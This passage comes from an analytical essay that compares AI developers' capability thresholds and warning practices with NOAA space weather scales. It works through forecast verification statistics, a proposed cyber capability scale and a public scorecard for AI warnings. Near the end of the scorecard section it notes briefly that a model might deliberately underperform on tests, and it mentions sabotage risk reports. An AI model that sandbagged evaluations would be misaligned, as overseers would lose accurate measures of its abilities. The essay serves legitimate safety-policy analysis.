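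Google DeepMind, by contrast, added tracked capability levels below its critical ones in April 2026. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the new levels should help the company spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. The companies also disagree about which dangers need a level. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation.

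Anthropic has found that it set some of its capability thresholds in the wrong place. Its first policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify stricter safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that only prompted more testing. In March 2025 it split its threshold for automating AI research in two and observed that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A storm scale also divides a continuous quantity, but all its levels are based on one measurement, whereas Anthropic's levels had to group abilities as different as weapons design and AI research.

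The research threshold has been the hardest to define. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI improves or merely doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace.

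The two readings differ greatly. If developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), and Anthropic's definition would require roughly that gain in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably produce much less, because computing power and other bottlenecks would still limit them.

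Version 3.4, in July, settled another ambiguity by clarifying that the threshold is crossed only if overall progress accelerates. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI's help, but AI research tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the pace, since two years at the slower rate would also give a ninefold gain. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress is no faster than before. It wants to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own improvement, and it acknowledges that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

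In both clarifications, Anthropic chose the reading that is harder to satisfy. That may be right for a threshold meant to mark runaway improvement, but the repeated changes make it hard to compare a March judgement with an August one. In version 3.3, in May, Anthropic also reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the change would "better track the threat model of concern". NOAA's users, by contrast, insisted that any new levels leave G1 to G4 unchanged.

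Clearer wording cannot remove the uncertainty near a threshold. When Anthropic said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its earlier research threshold, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI tightened security around Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Both companies in effect created an intermediate level for models that might have crossed a threshold. Anthropic's current policy also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for AI research.

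### Revising the cyber scale

The illustrative scale from C1 to C4 has several of these faults. A model that breaks into all ten protected systems is rated C4, the same as one that breaks into five. All the tests measure what the model does alone, so they could miss a model that is dangerous mainly when it assists people. The scale also requires a separate watch for each level, which is more than the forecasts can support. OpenAI's models went from solving 27 per cent of capture-the-flag exercises to 76 per cent in three months. On the scale's 40 exercises, that would be a rise from about 11 solved to about 30, passing both the C1 warning threshold of 14 and the alert threshold of 20.

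The revised version leaves the four original alert scores in place and adds to them. Its numbers are still placeholders.

| Level | Alert | Watch that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Solves 20 of 40 exercises | "C1 or C2" |
| C2 | Builds working exploits for 10 of 20 recent flaws, or gives beginners substantial help in a trial | "C1 or C2" |
| C3 | Finds and exploits an unknown flaw in 1 of 10 protected systems | "C3 or greater" |
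| C4 | Does so in 5 of 10 | "C3 or greater" |
| C4+1, C4+2 and so on | Does so in 5 of 10 with half the computing time, a quarter, and so on | "C3 or greater" |

The last row removes the scale's upper limit by adding a step each time the computing time is halved. Suppose testers allow 64 hours of computing time on standard hardware for each protected system. One model still exploits five of the ten systems at 32 hours and at 16, but fails at eight, so it is rated C4+2. Its successor succeeds all the way down to two hours and is rated C4+5. Both are C4 models, but the successor needs only an eighth of the computing time for the same attacks. The independent body that approved the first model's safeguards would review them again every three steps, because filters that are adequate against an occasional attack may fail against eight times as many.

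For the trial, beginners would try to break into a practice network, half of them with the model's help. The model would reach C2 if those with help succeeded at least 20 percentage points more often. If 10 per cent succeed without the model and 30 per cent with it, groups of 30 give a standard error of about 10 points, so chance could easily hide or exaggerate the difference. Groups of 100 would reduce the error to between five and six points.

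With only two kinds of watch, a developer would sometimes prepare more than it needs to. A "C3 or greater" watch would require it to build and test the C4 safeguards even if the model turned out to be C3. To avoid this extra work, the developer would have to forecast whether the model will be C3 or C4, which it probably cannot do. If the finished model's test results are unclear, the developer would publish the rating as, for example, "C3, C4 not ruled out" and apply the C4 safeguards until further tests settle the rating.

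The tests would also need regular replacement. Once a model scores above 90 per cent on one, testers would write a harder version and run the last two models on both versions, so that readers could connect the old scores to the new ones. The makers of the protected systems keep repairing them, so a later model might score lower only because the systems had become safer. Testers could detect this by running an older model on the updated systems as well.

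## Whether forecasts can be checked when the worst events are rare

Under the revised cyber scale, a developer issues a watch when it estimates at least a 25 per cent chance that its next model will reach a dangerous level. The accuracy of such estimates is hard to judge from a single watch, because a 25 per cent chance is compatible with either outcome. Judging it requires a long record that includes the models for which the developer issued no watch.

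NOAA's archive of daily probabilities for M-class and X-class solar flares goes back to 1996. *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)* (Camporeale and Berger, 2025) compared 26 years of these forecasts with the flares that followed. The study was partly prompted by a conversation with a representative of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, who said that people routinely used the forecast assuming that someone regularly checked it. The last comprehensive check that Camporeale and Berger knew of covered forecasts only through 2008.

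### Hits, misses and false alarms

A yes-or-no forecast can turn out in four ways. A hit is an event that forecasters predicted, and a miss is one they did not. A false alarm is a predicted event that never came, and a correct negative is a quiet day that forecasters expected to be quiet. NOAA publishes probabilities, so Camporeale and Berger had to choose a cut-off at which a forecast would count as a yes. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, their results imply roughly these counts for X-class flares one day ahead:

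| | Flare | No flare |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast yes | 20 hits | 32 false alarms |
| Forecast no | 234 misses | 9,542 correct negatives |

X-class flares, which cause R3 blackouts or worse, occurred on 254 of the 9,828 days, a base rate of 2.6 per cent. NOAA correctly forecast 20 of those 254 days, so its probability of detection was 8 per cent. Of its 52 forecasts of an X-class flare, 32 were wrong, a false alarm ratio of just over 60 per cent.

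NOAA was right on 97.3 per cent of days, but a forecaster who always predicted no event would have been right on 97.4 per cent. Weather forecasters met this problem in 1884, when a researcher named Finley reported that more than 95 per cent of his tornado forecasts were correct. Three papers soon criticised his method, as *Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (Kubo, Den and Ishii, 2017) recounts, and the dispute led to better measures.

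The true skill statistic is the probability of detection minus the false positive rate, the share of quiet days with a false alarm. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a forecaster who always gives the same answer. NOAA had false alarms on 32 of 9,574 quiet days (0.3 per cent), and its score is about 0.08. When quiet days are this common, 1,000 more false alarms would lower the score by only 0.10, so a forecaster can score high despite many false alarms.

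The Heidke score measures improvement over chance. If NOAA had assigned its 52 yes forecasts to random days, it would have been right on an average of 9,525 days. It was right on 9,562, a gain of 37 days. Perfect forecasts would have gained 303, so the score is 37 divided by 303, or 0.12.

### Scoring the probabilities themselves

Turning a probability into a yes or no loses information, since forecasts of 51 and 95 per cent both become a yes. The Brier score avoids this by averaging, over all days, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a flare, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.64 if a flare occurs and 0.04 if none does.

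Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks the chance of a flare is 3 per cent can expect a score of 0.029 by saying so, and 0.058 by saying 20 per cent. But when events are rare, even uninformative forecasts get good Brier scores. Always forecasting no X-class flare scores 0.026, and repeating the base rate every day scores 0.025. The useful figure is therefore forecast skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on the score of a simple reference forecast like these.

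Two other checks separate qualities that the Brier score combines. Checking reliability, or calibration, means seeing whether flares occurred on about 10 per cent of the days with a 10 per cent forecast, 20 per cent of the days with a 20 per cent forecast, and so on. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a forecast ranks days by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen flare day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen quiet day, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

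### Whether simple methods do as well as NOAA

Camporeale and Berger compared NOAA's forecasts with simple methods that need very little computation. One was persistence, which assumes that tomorrow will be like today. Three statistical methods used the sunspot number and the number of days since the last flare, and were fitted only to data available at the time. Another baseline averaged the simple methods. They concluded that NOAA's forecasts did no better than these baselines, were poorly calibrated, and produced too many false alarms.

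Their results for X-class flares one day ahead show how much the verdict depends on the measure:

| Measure | NOAA, 50% cut-off | NOAA, 5% cut-off | Persistence | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 8% | 93% | 21% | 0% |
| False alarm ratio | 61% | 93% | 79% | no alarms |
| Accuracy | 97% | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| True skill statistic | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Heidke score | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0 |
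| Brier score | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The conclusion holds at the 50 per cent cut-off. Persistence identified about 53 flare days and NOAA only 20, although persistence also had about 200 false alarms. M-class flares occurred on a fifth of days, and for these NOAA, persistence and the average of the baselines all had Heidke scores of 0.46 or 0.47.

NOAA's probabilities themselves score well against the baselines. For X-class flares, their AUC is 0.87, well above the best baseline's 0.80. They also have the lowest Brier score, though to two decimal places logistic regression, one of the statistical methods, ties with them. Camporeale and Berger discount the Brier score because a low one is easy to get when events are rare. That is a fair warning, but the AUC doesn't improve merely because events are rare. The objection is also weaker for M-class flares,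 where NOAA's Brier score was 0.11. Repeating the base rate would have scored 0.16, so NOAA's skill was about one third.

Camporeale and Berger's argument that NOAA's forecasts are poorly calibrated is weaker, because it wrongly assumes that a well-calibrated forecast should have its highest true skill statistic with a cut-off near 50 per cent. They found that NOAA's forecasts had theirs with a cut-off of 5 per cent.

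Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster lowers the cut-off just enough to predict a flare on one more day, when the chance of a flare is 5 per cent. On average, the probability of detection rises by 0.05 ÷ 254, or about 0.0002, and the false positive rate rises by 0.95 ÷ 9,574, or about 0.0001. The first increase is about twice the second, so the score improves. If the chance is 2 per cent, the increases are about 0.00008 and 0.0001, so the score gets worse. The two increases are equal when the chance is 254 ÷ 9,828, the base rate.

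A calibrated forecast for X-class flares therefore does best with a cut-off at the base rate, 2.6 per cent. NOAA issues only certain values, starting with 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent, so the first value above the base rate is 5. For M-class flares, the base rate is 20.6 per cent and NOAA's best cut-off was 20. A well-calibrated forecast would produce both results, but a badly calibrated one could too.

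Comparing forecast probabilities with how often flares occurred tests their calibration directly. NOAA's one-day M-class probabilities match the observed frequencies well. When NOAA gave an 80 per cent chance of an M-class flare three days ahead, flares occurred on only about 60 per cent of those days. X-class forecasts above 20 per cent were generally too high, though NOAA issued few of them. The calibration fault in NOAA's forecasts is therefore a tendency to overstate the higher risks, not the under-confidence that Camporeale and Berger inferred from the low cut-off.

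They also tested two situations that matter to astronauts. After more than 30 days without an X-class flare, a 5 per cent cut-off caught 56 of 66 flare days but raised 1,257 false alarms. The ten missed flares could be deadly for a crew outside its spacecraft. Even so, the forecast separated riskier days from safer ones. Flares came on 4.3 per cent of the days with an alarm and 0.2 per cent of the days without one, a ratio of about 25. An alarm issued at a 5 per cent chance will be false about 19 times in 20 even if the probabilities are perfect.

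The other test covered the three days after each X-class flare, when mission planners want to know whether it is safe to go out. NOAA's forecast was below 5 per cent on only 38 of the 614 days that turned out quiet, which Camporeale and Berger saw as a strong bias towards over-warning. But another flare came on 151 of the 765 days in this group, or 20 per cent, so most of these days did carry a risk above 5 per cent. NOAA was right not to promise safety, but its inability to pick out the safe days is a serious limitation for planners.

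### Over-forecasting at the Met Office

British forecasters have had similar trouble beating simple reference forecasts. Sharpe and Murray (2017), in *Verification of Space Weather Forecasts issued by the Met Office*, examined 19 months of daily forecasts starting in April 2015. Storms of G1 or above occurred on 18 per cent of days and M-class flares on 9 per cent, both less often than the forecast probabilities implied.

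Sharpe and Murray compared the forecasts with a reference based on how often each level had occurred in the previous 180 days for storms and 120 days for flares. They scored both with a version of the Brier score that covers several levels at once. Only the first-day storm forecast was clearly better than the reference, and only in the last of the 12-month periods they tested. Still, the forecasts tended to give higher probabilities on days when storms or flares occurred, with a first-day AUC of 0.76 for storms and 0.87 for flares.

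Forecasters may have over-forecast partly because they applied lower thresholds than the official ones. Their storm probabilities matched the frequency of days when Kp reached about 4 better than the frequency of days when it reached 5, the threshold for G1. For flares, Sharpe and Murray concluded that forecasters were unintentionally using a threshold below M-class. If experts drift from a numerical threshold they use every day, AI developers could easily drift from one defined by a phrase such as "significant help".

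In Japan, Kubo and colleagues compared 16 years of flare forecasts with persistence and could not establish that either was better overall. In all three countries, forecasters struggled to beat simple methods on at least some measures. These comparisons were possible only because the centres kept every forecast, including the thousands for days when nothing happened.

### Extreme events

Sharpe and Murray did not score storms of G3 and above or X-class flares separately, because too few occurred in 19 months. Even with 254 flare days, NOAA's 8 per cent probability of detection is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 5 to 12 per cent, by a standard formula that Kubo and colleagues recommend for small samples. G5 conditions occur on about four days in a solar cycle. If forecasters predicted three of the four, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 30 to 95 per cent.

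Many measures also shrink towards zero as events become rarer, even if the forecast still contains useful information. The extremal dependence index is designed to avoid this, and the World Meteorological Organization includes it among the measures it recommends for rare events. It uses the probability of detection (H) and the false positive rate (F):

Index = (ln F − ln H) ÷ (ln F + ln H)

A random forecast, for which H equals F, scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1. Suppose a forecaster detects 10 per cent of strong storms with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and 1 per cent of extreme storms with a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent. The true skill statistic falls from 0.09 for strong storms to about 0.01 for extreme storms, but the index is one third for both.

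For NOAA's X-class forecasts at the 50 per cent cut-off, H is 0.079 and F is 0.0033. The index is therefore (−5.70 + 2.54) ÷ (−5.70 − 2.54), or about 0.38, compared with 0.42 for persistence. At the 5 per cent cut-off, NOAA's index rises to about 0.88. The index does not vanish as events become rarer, but it still depends on the cut-off and cannot make up for a shortage of events.

People often judge forecasts of extreme events by looking only at the disasters and asking who predicted them. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use the case to illustrate how always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy if people judge forecasts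 only after a catastrophe.

Judging forecasts only on the highest outcomes can make a deliberately bad forecast look better than an honest one. A simulation showed this with 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. An honest forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast exactly that. An "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5. Over all the outcomes, the honest forecaster's average squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Over the highest 5 per cent, the honest forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was only 1.61.

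The probability of detection has the same flaw when reported alone, because it ignores every day without an event. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast rather than by the outcome. Forecasters can also use scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme values but still count every forecast. After an AI disaster, someone who had predicted it every year would attract attention, but only their full list of predictions would show whether they had any skill.

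Forecasts of the very worst storms can hardly be checked, because so few such storms have occurred. In 2012 Riley extrapolated from the sizes of past storms and estimated that a storm as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859 had about a 12 per cent chance of occurring in a given decade, which implies one about every 80 years. In 2019 Moriña and colleagues modelled the intervals between past storms instead and put the chance below 2 per cent, which implies less than one every 500 years or so.

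Grid operators have to plan for both estimates, because waiting will not soon show which is right. The chance of a decade without a Carrington-class storm is 88 per cent under the higher estimate and about 98 per cent under the lower, so each quiet decade favours the lower estimate only slightly. It would take more than 200 quiet years to favour it by ten to one. A single such storm would favour the higher estimate by six to one, but by then the warning would be of little use.

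### Forecasts of AI catastrophe and AI capability

Forecasters who predict that a model will pass a given test by June can check the result in June, but they may not live to see whether their estimate of the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic was accurate. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, collected both kinds of forecast.

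Its experts estimated the yearly chance of a large epidemic at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched leading virologists on a laboratory test. By the same arithmetic as for the storms, it would take about 190 years without such an epidemic to favour the lower figure by ten to one, and AI models would be very different long before then.

The capability forecast proved wrong within months. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests in April 2025 found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so.

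A later survey erred in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict a trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some had the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The outcome was the share who completed all three core tasks:

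| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, people with strong forecasting records | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two results amounts to about one person, so it could easily be chance. But the forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. The two studies suggest that people underestimated how soon AI would pass an expert test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. A record of test scores alone would not have shown the second error. The trial also provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

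These results hardly changed the forecasts of catastrophe. After the trial, the median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and 30 of the 65 people who answered again left their estimates unchanged. The experts in the earlier study had expected the risk to be five times higher once AI matched the virologists. AI had done so before the second survey began, yet the median estimate in that survey was still only 0.3 per cent before the trial. The two groups were different people answering slightly different questions, so neither has contradicted itself, but the outcome is unlikely to show which group's estimate was closer.

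People who forecast capabilities well may still be somewhat more credible when they forecast harm. The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18 per cent before seeing the result, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole group. This is weak evidence for the lower figure, because skill at predicting a laboratory trial may not carry over to predicting an epidemic.

### When a trend breaks

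Developers mostly forecast capability by extending a trend from earlier models. Anthropic's original sixfold safety margin depended on such forecasts, and the company later admitted that it could not confidently predict capability across such a margin.

A recent example is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Loss falls smoothly as models improve and has no top score for them to reach, so it might seem the closest AI equivalent of a magnetometer. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures and proposed loss as a measure that developers could share. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), developers would commit not to pass agreed limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

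*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the old trend in February would have expected a fall of less than 0.02 by November, while the new trend gives almost 0.12. The difference equals more than four years of progress at the old rate.

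It is unclear how long the new trend will last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied its accumulated research all at once. If so, the steep part is catch-up and should flatten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the trend's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. He doubts this, but notes that the sample was small. Because the break is so recent, a forecaster should give weight to both slopes.

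Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave much about a model's abilities uncertain. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. He also quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

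Epoch AI, a research group, found an earlier break in April 2024, when the best score on its index of general capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast. This was around the time that developers turned to models that reason at length. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four capability measures. The fourth measure allowed models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and a developer relying on it alone would have seen no change.

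Extrapolating trends can also produce forecasts that are too high. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolated estimates of how long a task AI can complete. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap reflects the difference between tidy test problems and ordinary work rather than forecasting error, so forecasters need to specify the test that will be used to check a forecast.

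Forecasts that extrapolate AI capability trends share a weakness with persistence forecasts of solar flares, which assume that the Sun's current level of activity will continue. Persistence forecasts do well while the Sun stays quiet or stays active, but fail on the day it changes. In the same way, extending a straight trend line does well until a new training method arrives, which is when a warning would be most useful.

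### A public scorecard for AI warnings

The public record of AI warnings is still very short. At least three times, OpenAI has warned that a model might reach one of its levels, and each time it later treated a model as having reached that level. Three successes out of three are consistent with a true success rate as low as 44 per cent. The count also excludes any forecasts the company made privately.

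A scorecard could turn such notices into evidence. The design below, which no developer or regulator uses, applies lessons from flare forecasting to levels such as C1 to C4.

| Rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Before each major model, the developer publishes a probability for every level, even when it issues no watch | Judging forecasts only after a dramatic event |
| Each entry names the test version, the score that counts and a deadline | Drifting from the stated threshold, as the Met Office's flare forecasters seem to have done |
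| Probabilities can go below 1 per cent | Treating a small risk and no risk alike |
| An outside body stores the entries and decides the outcomes | Developers rewriting forecasts or marking their own work |
| An entry lapses if the developer does not test the model by the deadline | Counting a delay as a correct negative |
| The scorecard includes all four counts, the Brier score, a reliability table and margins of error | Choosing the one measure that looks best |
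| Simple baselines appear beside every forecast | Mistaking an easy prediction for skill |

Three baselines would be enough to start with. The "no change" baseline assumes that the next model will not reach a new level. The base rate uses the share of earlier models that reached a new level. The trend baseline extends the scores of the last three models by a fixed formula. A developer's forecasts should have to beat the trend baseline, since anyone with the published scores could calculate it.

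Suppose a developer has made six forecasts that its next model would reach a new level. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Developer | Trend | Base rate | New level reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 33% | No |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 33% | No |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 33% | Yes |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 33% | No |
| 5 | 70% | 50% | 33% | Yes |
| 6 | 40% | 50% | 33% | Yes |
| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.185 | 0.28 | |

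A forecast of "no change" has a Brier score of 0.5, the worst of all, because AI models improve far more steadily than the Sun changes. If the developer issues a watch whenever its forecast probability is 25 per cent or above, it has three hits, one false alarm, no misses and two correct negatives. Whether 25 per cent is the right cut-off depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are, but the Brier score doesn't use a cut-off. The developer's Brier score is about a third better than the trend forecast's. With six forecasts, a lead of that size could be luck. It would take about ten forecasts for the same lead to be two standard errors above zero.

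One developer might need several years to make ten forecasts. Five developers that each release two major models a year would make ten in one year, provided they used the same levels and tests. That is a strong practical argument for a shared scale. The results would still be provisional, because models from the same period tend to improve together, so their forecasts will often be wrong together. Judging whether forecasts were right may also get harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, and a test can mislead if a model deliberately underperforms.

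Developers may object that the scores would help their competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that its reviewers found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could speed up other developers. A scorecard needs much less disclosure. A developer could publish its probability, the test's name and whether the model passed, and give the detailed results only to the outside body. Competition also does not rule out disclosure, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their loss curves.

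Forecasts of catastrophe belong on a separate page with no overall score, since almost any low forecast would look accurate after years without a disaster. Some of the estimates behind them can still go on the scorecard. In the hospital example, the developer estimated that 10 per cent of criminal groups would get past its safeguards and that 25 per cent of those groups would then break in. It could publish both estimates as forecasts before hiring testers to attack the model and a practice network. Repeated attempts by the testers could show that 10 per cent was too low, but they would not measure how many criminal groups exist or how often a real break-in would shut a hospital down.

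## How many false alarms to accept

If a developer's forecasts are well calibrated, a watch issued at a 25 per cent chance will be a false alarm three times in four. Whether that is too often depends on how much it costs to prepare and how much people would lose if nobody prepared. Meteorologists have used a simple rule to compare these two amounts since at least the 1950s.

### The cost-loss rule

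Suppose protecting against an event costs C, and the event causes a loss of L if nobody has prepared. If the chance of the event is p, doing nothing loses p × L on average, while protecting costs C whether or not the event happens. Protection is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C ÷ L. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) judged people's choices in a laboratory game by this rule.

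If protection works only partly, L should be only the part of the loss it prevents. For example, if protection costs 1 and prevents all of a loss of 50, it is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above 2 per cent. If it prevents only half the loss, the chance has to be above 4 per cent.

Under this rule, it can be sensible to accept a very high share of false alarms. A user with a cost of 1 and a loss of 50 should act on warnings even if 97 per cent of them are false, because each false alarm wastes only 1 and each event the user prepares for saves 49.

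The rule can also help set the cut-off for an AI watch. Suppose a developer can build a safeguard early for $10 million, and would lose $50 million in total if a model reached the level before the safeguard was ready. The developer should start building at a 20 per cent chance, so a watch issued only at 25 per cent would come slightly too late.

### One forecast and three users

Camporeale and Berger examined NOAA's forecasts for 9,828 days, 254 of which had X-class flares. With a 5 per cent cut-off, the forecasts detected 93 per cent of the flare days, giving 236 hits and 18 misses. If, for illustration, 90 per cent of the warnings were false, there would be about 2,360 warnings in total.

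If protection costs 1 a day and an unprotected flare costs 50, a user who follows the warnings pays 2,360 for protection and loses 900 to the 18 missed flares, a total of 3,260. The table compares this total with those for other policies and for users with more or less to lose. The "rare warnings" are the 52 that NOAA's forecasts would have produced with a 50 per cent cut-off, which would have caught only 20 flare days.

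| Policy | Total cost if a flare costs 5 | If it costs 50 | If it costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 1,270 | 12,700 | 127,000 |
| Follow the rare warnings | 1,222 | 11,752 | 117,052 |
| Follow the frequent warnings | 2,450 | 3,260 | 11,360 |
| Always protect | 9,828 | 9,828 | 9,828 |

Each user has a different best policy. The frequent warnings save the middle user about three-quarters of the cost of doing nothing, but the user with the least to lose would do better to ignore them. The user with the most to lose should take precautions every day.

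The dividing lines follow from the rule. One in ten of the frequent warnings comes true, so acting on them is worthwhile only if the loss is more than ten times the cost of protecting. On days without a warning, the chance of a flare is 0.24 per cent (18 in 7,468). A user whose loss is more than about 415 times the cost should therefore protect every day and has no use for the forecast.

The actual share of false warnings was 93 per cent, which means about 3,300 warnings. Following them would cost the middle user about 4,200, still the lowest of the four policies. No single cut-off suits all three users, but NOAA lets each choose their own by publishing the probability.

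These totals hold only if users respond to the two-thousandth warning as readily as to the first. Camporeale and Berger suggest that mission planners may instead ignore a forecast with so many false alarms.

### Whether people stop responding

Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and much of the evidence comes from tornadoes. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, allowing for tornado strength and other factors. It estimated 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

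That is a large effect, and it was measured in actual casualties rather than in what people say they would do. But casualties are only indirect evidence that people ignored warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis did not account for.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. They surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and compared the answers with each county's false-alarm record. Respondents guessed that 39 per cent of warnings in their area were false, but the average in their counties was almost 90 per cent. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted neither people's guesses nor whether they reported acting on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, slightly more likely to report acting.

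Many respondents also reacted calmly to false alarms. They reported much more relief and gratitude than they had while the warning was in force, but no more anger. About 58 per cent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, although 44 per cent said it would make them more critical.

People may describe their own behavior too favorably in self-reports like these. The county ratios were also imprecise, because counties averaged only about 13 warnings in five years. Lim and colleagues note that Trainor and colleagues, who had earlier surveyed 804 people across the country, did find less protective action in counties with more false alarms. There is probably some cry-wolf effect for tornadoes, but its size is uncertain.

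Experiments can vary the false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives details of the task for 354 students. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $5,000, so the rule recommends salting at a 20 per cent chance of freezing. The computer used a different cut-off for each group over 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing:

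| Computer's cut-off | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Missed freezes | Cost of always obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but participants followed the advice most closely at the middle two cut-offs and least at 40 per cent, perhaps because they could see that the computer was missing freezes. Raising the cut-off from 20 to 30 per cent did not significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Telling participants the chance of freezing improved their decisions and compliance.

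The experiment is good evidence against raising a cut-off slightly to win back trust. It is weaker evidence about flare warnings, because the experiment's false alarm ratios ranged only from 53 to 68 per cent.

In the flare example, the cry-wolf effect would justify issuing fewer warnings only if the middle user ignored about nine in ten of the frequent warnings. If that user ignores half of them at random, the total cost rises from 3,260 to 7,980, which is still well below the 11,752 for obeying every rare warning.

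### Reaction fatigue among users of the NOAA scales

Some users of NOAA's scales have developed what Pechkis and colleagues call "reaction fatigue". This can happen even when forecasts are correct, because some users take NOAA's list of possible effects for a level to mean that those effects will occur. When a G3 storm arrives as forecast and their equipment works normally, the warning seems wrong to them.

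Pechkis and colleagues do not say how many users feel this way or whether any failed to prepare for a serious storm as a result. Still, NOAA would have to explain how often each effect occurs at a given level, and for whom, because better forecasts of Kp would not solve the problem.

An AI company could cause the same fatigue even with an accurate capability rating. If it announces that a model can help with cyberattacks and its customers notice no attacks, they may conclude the announcement was wrong. The company should therefore state separately how confident it is that the model has the ability and how likely it thinks harm is to occur.

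### How agencies limit the damage

Weather agencies can reduce the cost of false alarms as well as their number. For example, they can issue notices in stages so that users can start with inexpensive steps, such as loading extra fuel on a plane. A power company can postpone maintenance when a storm is possible and resume it if the storm doesn't come.

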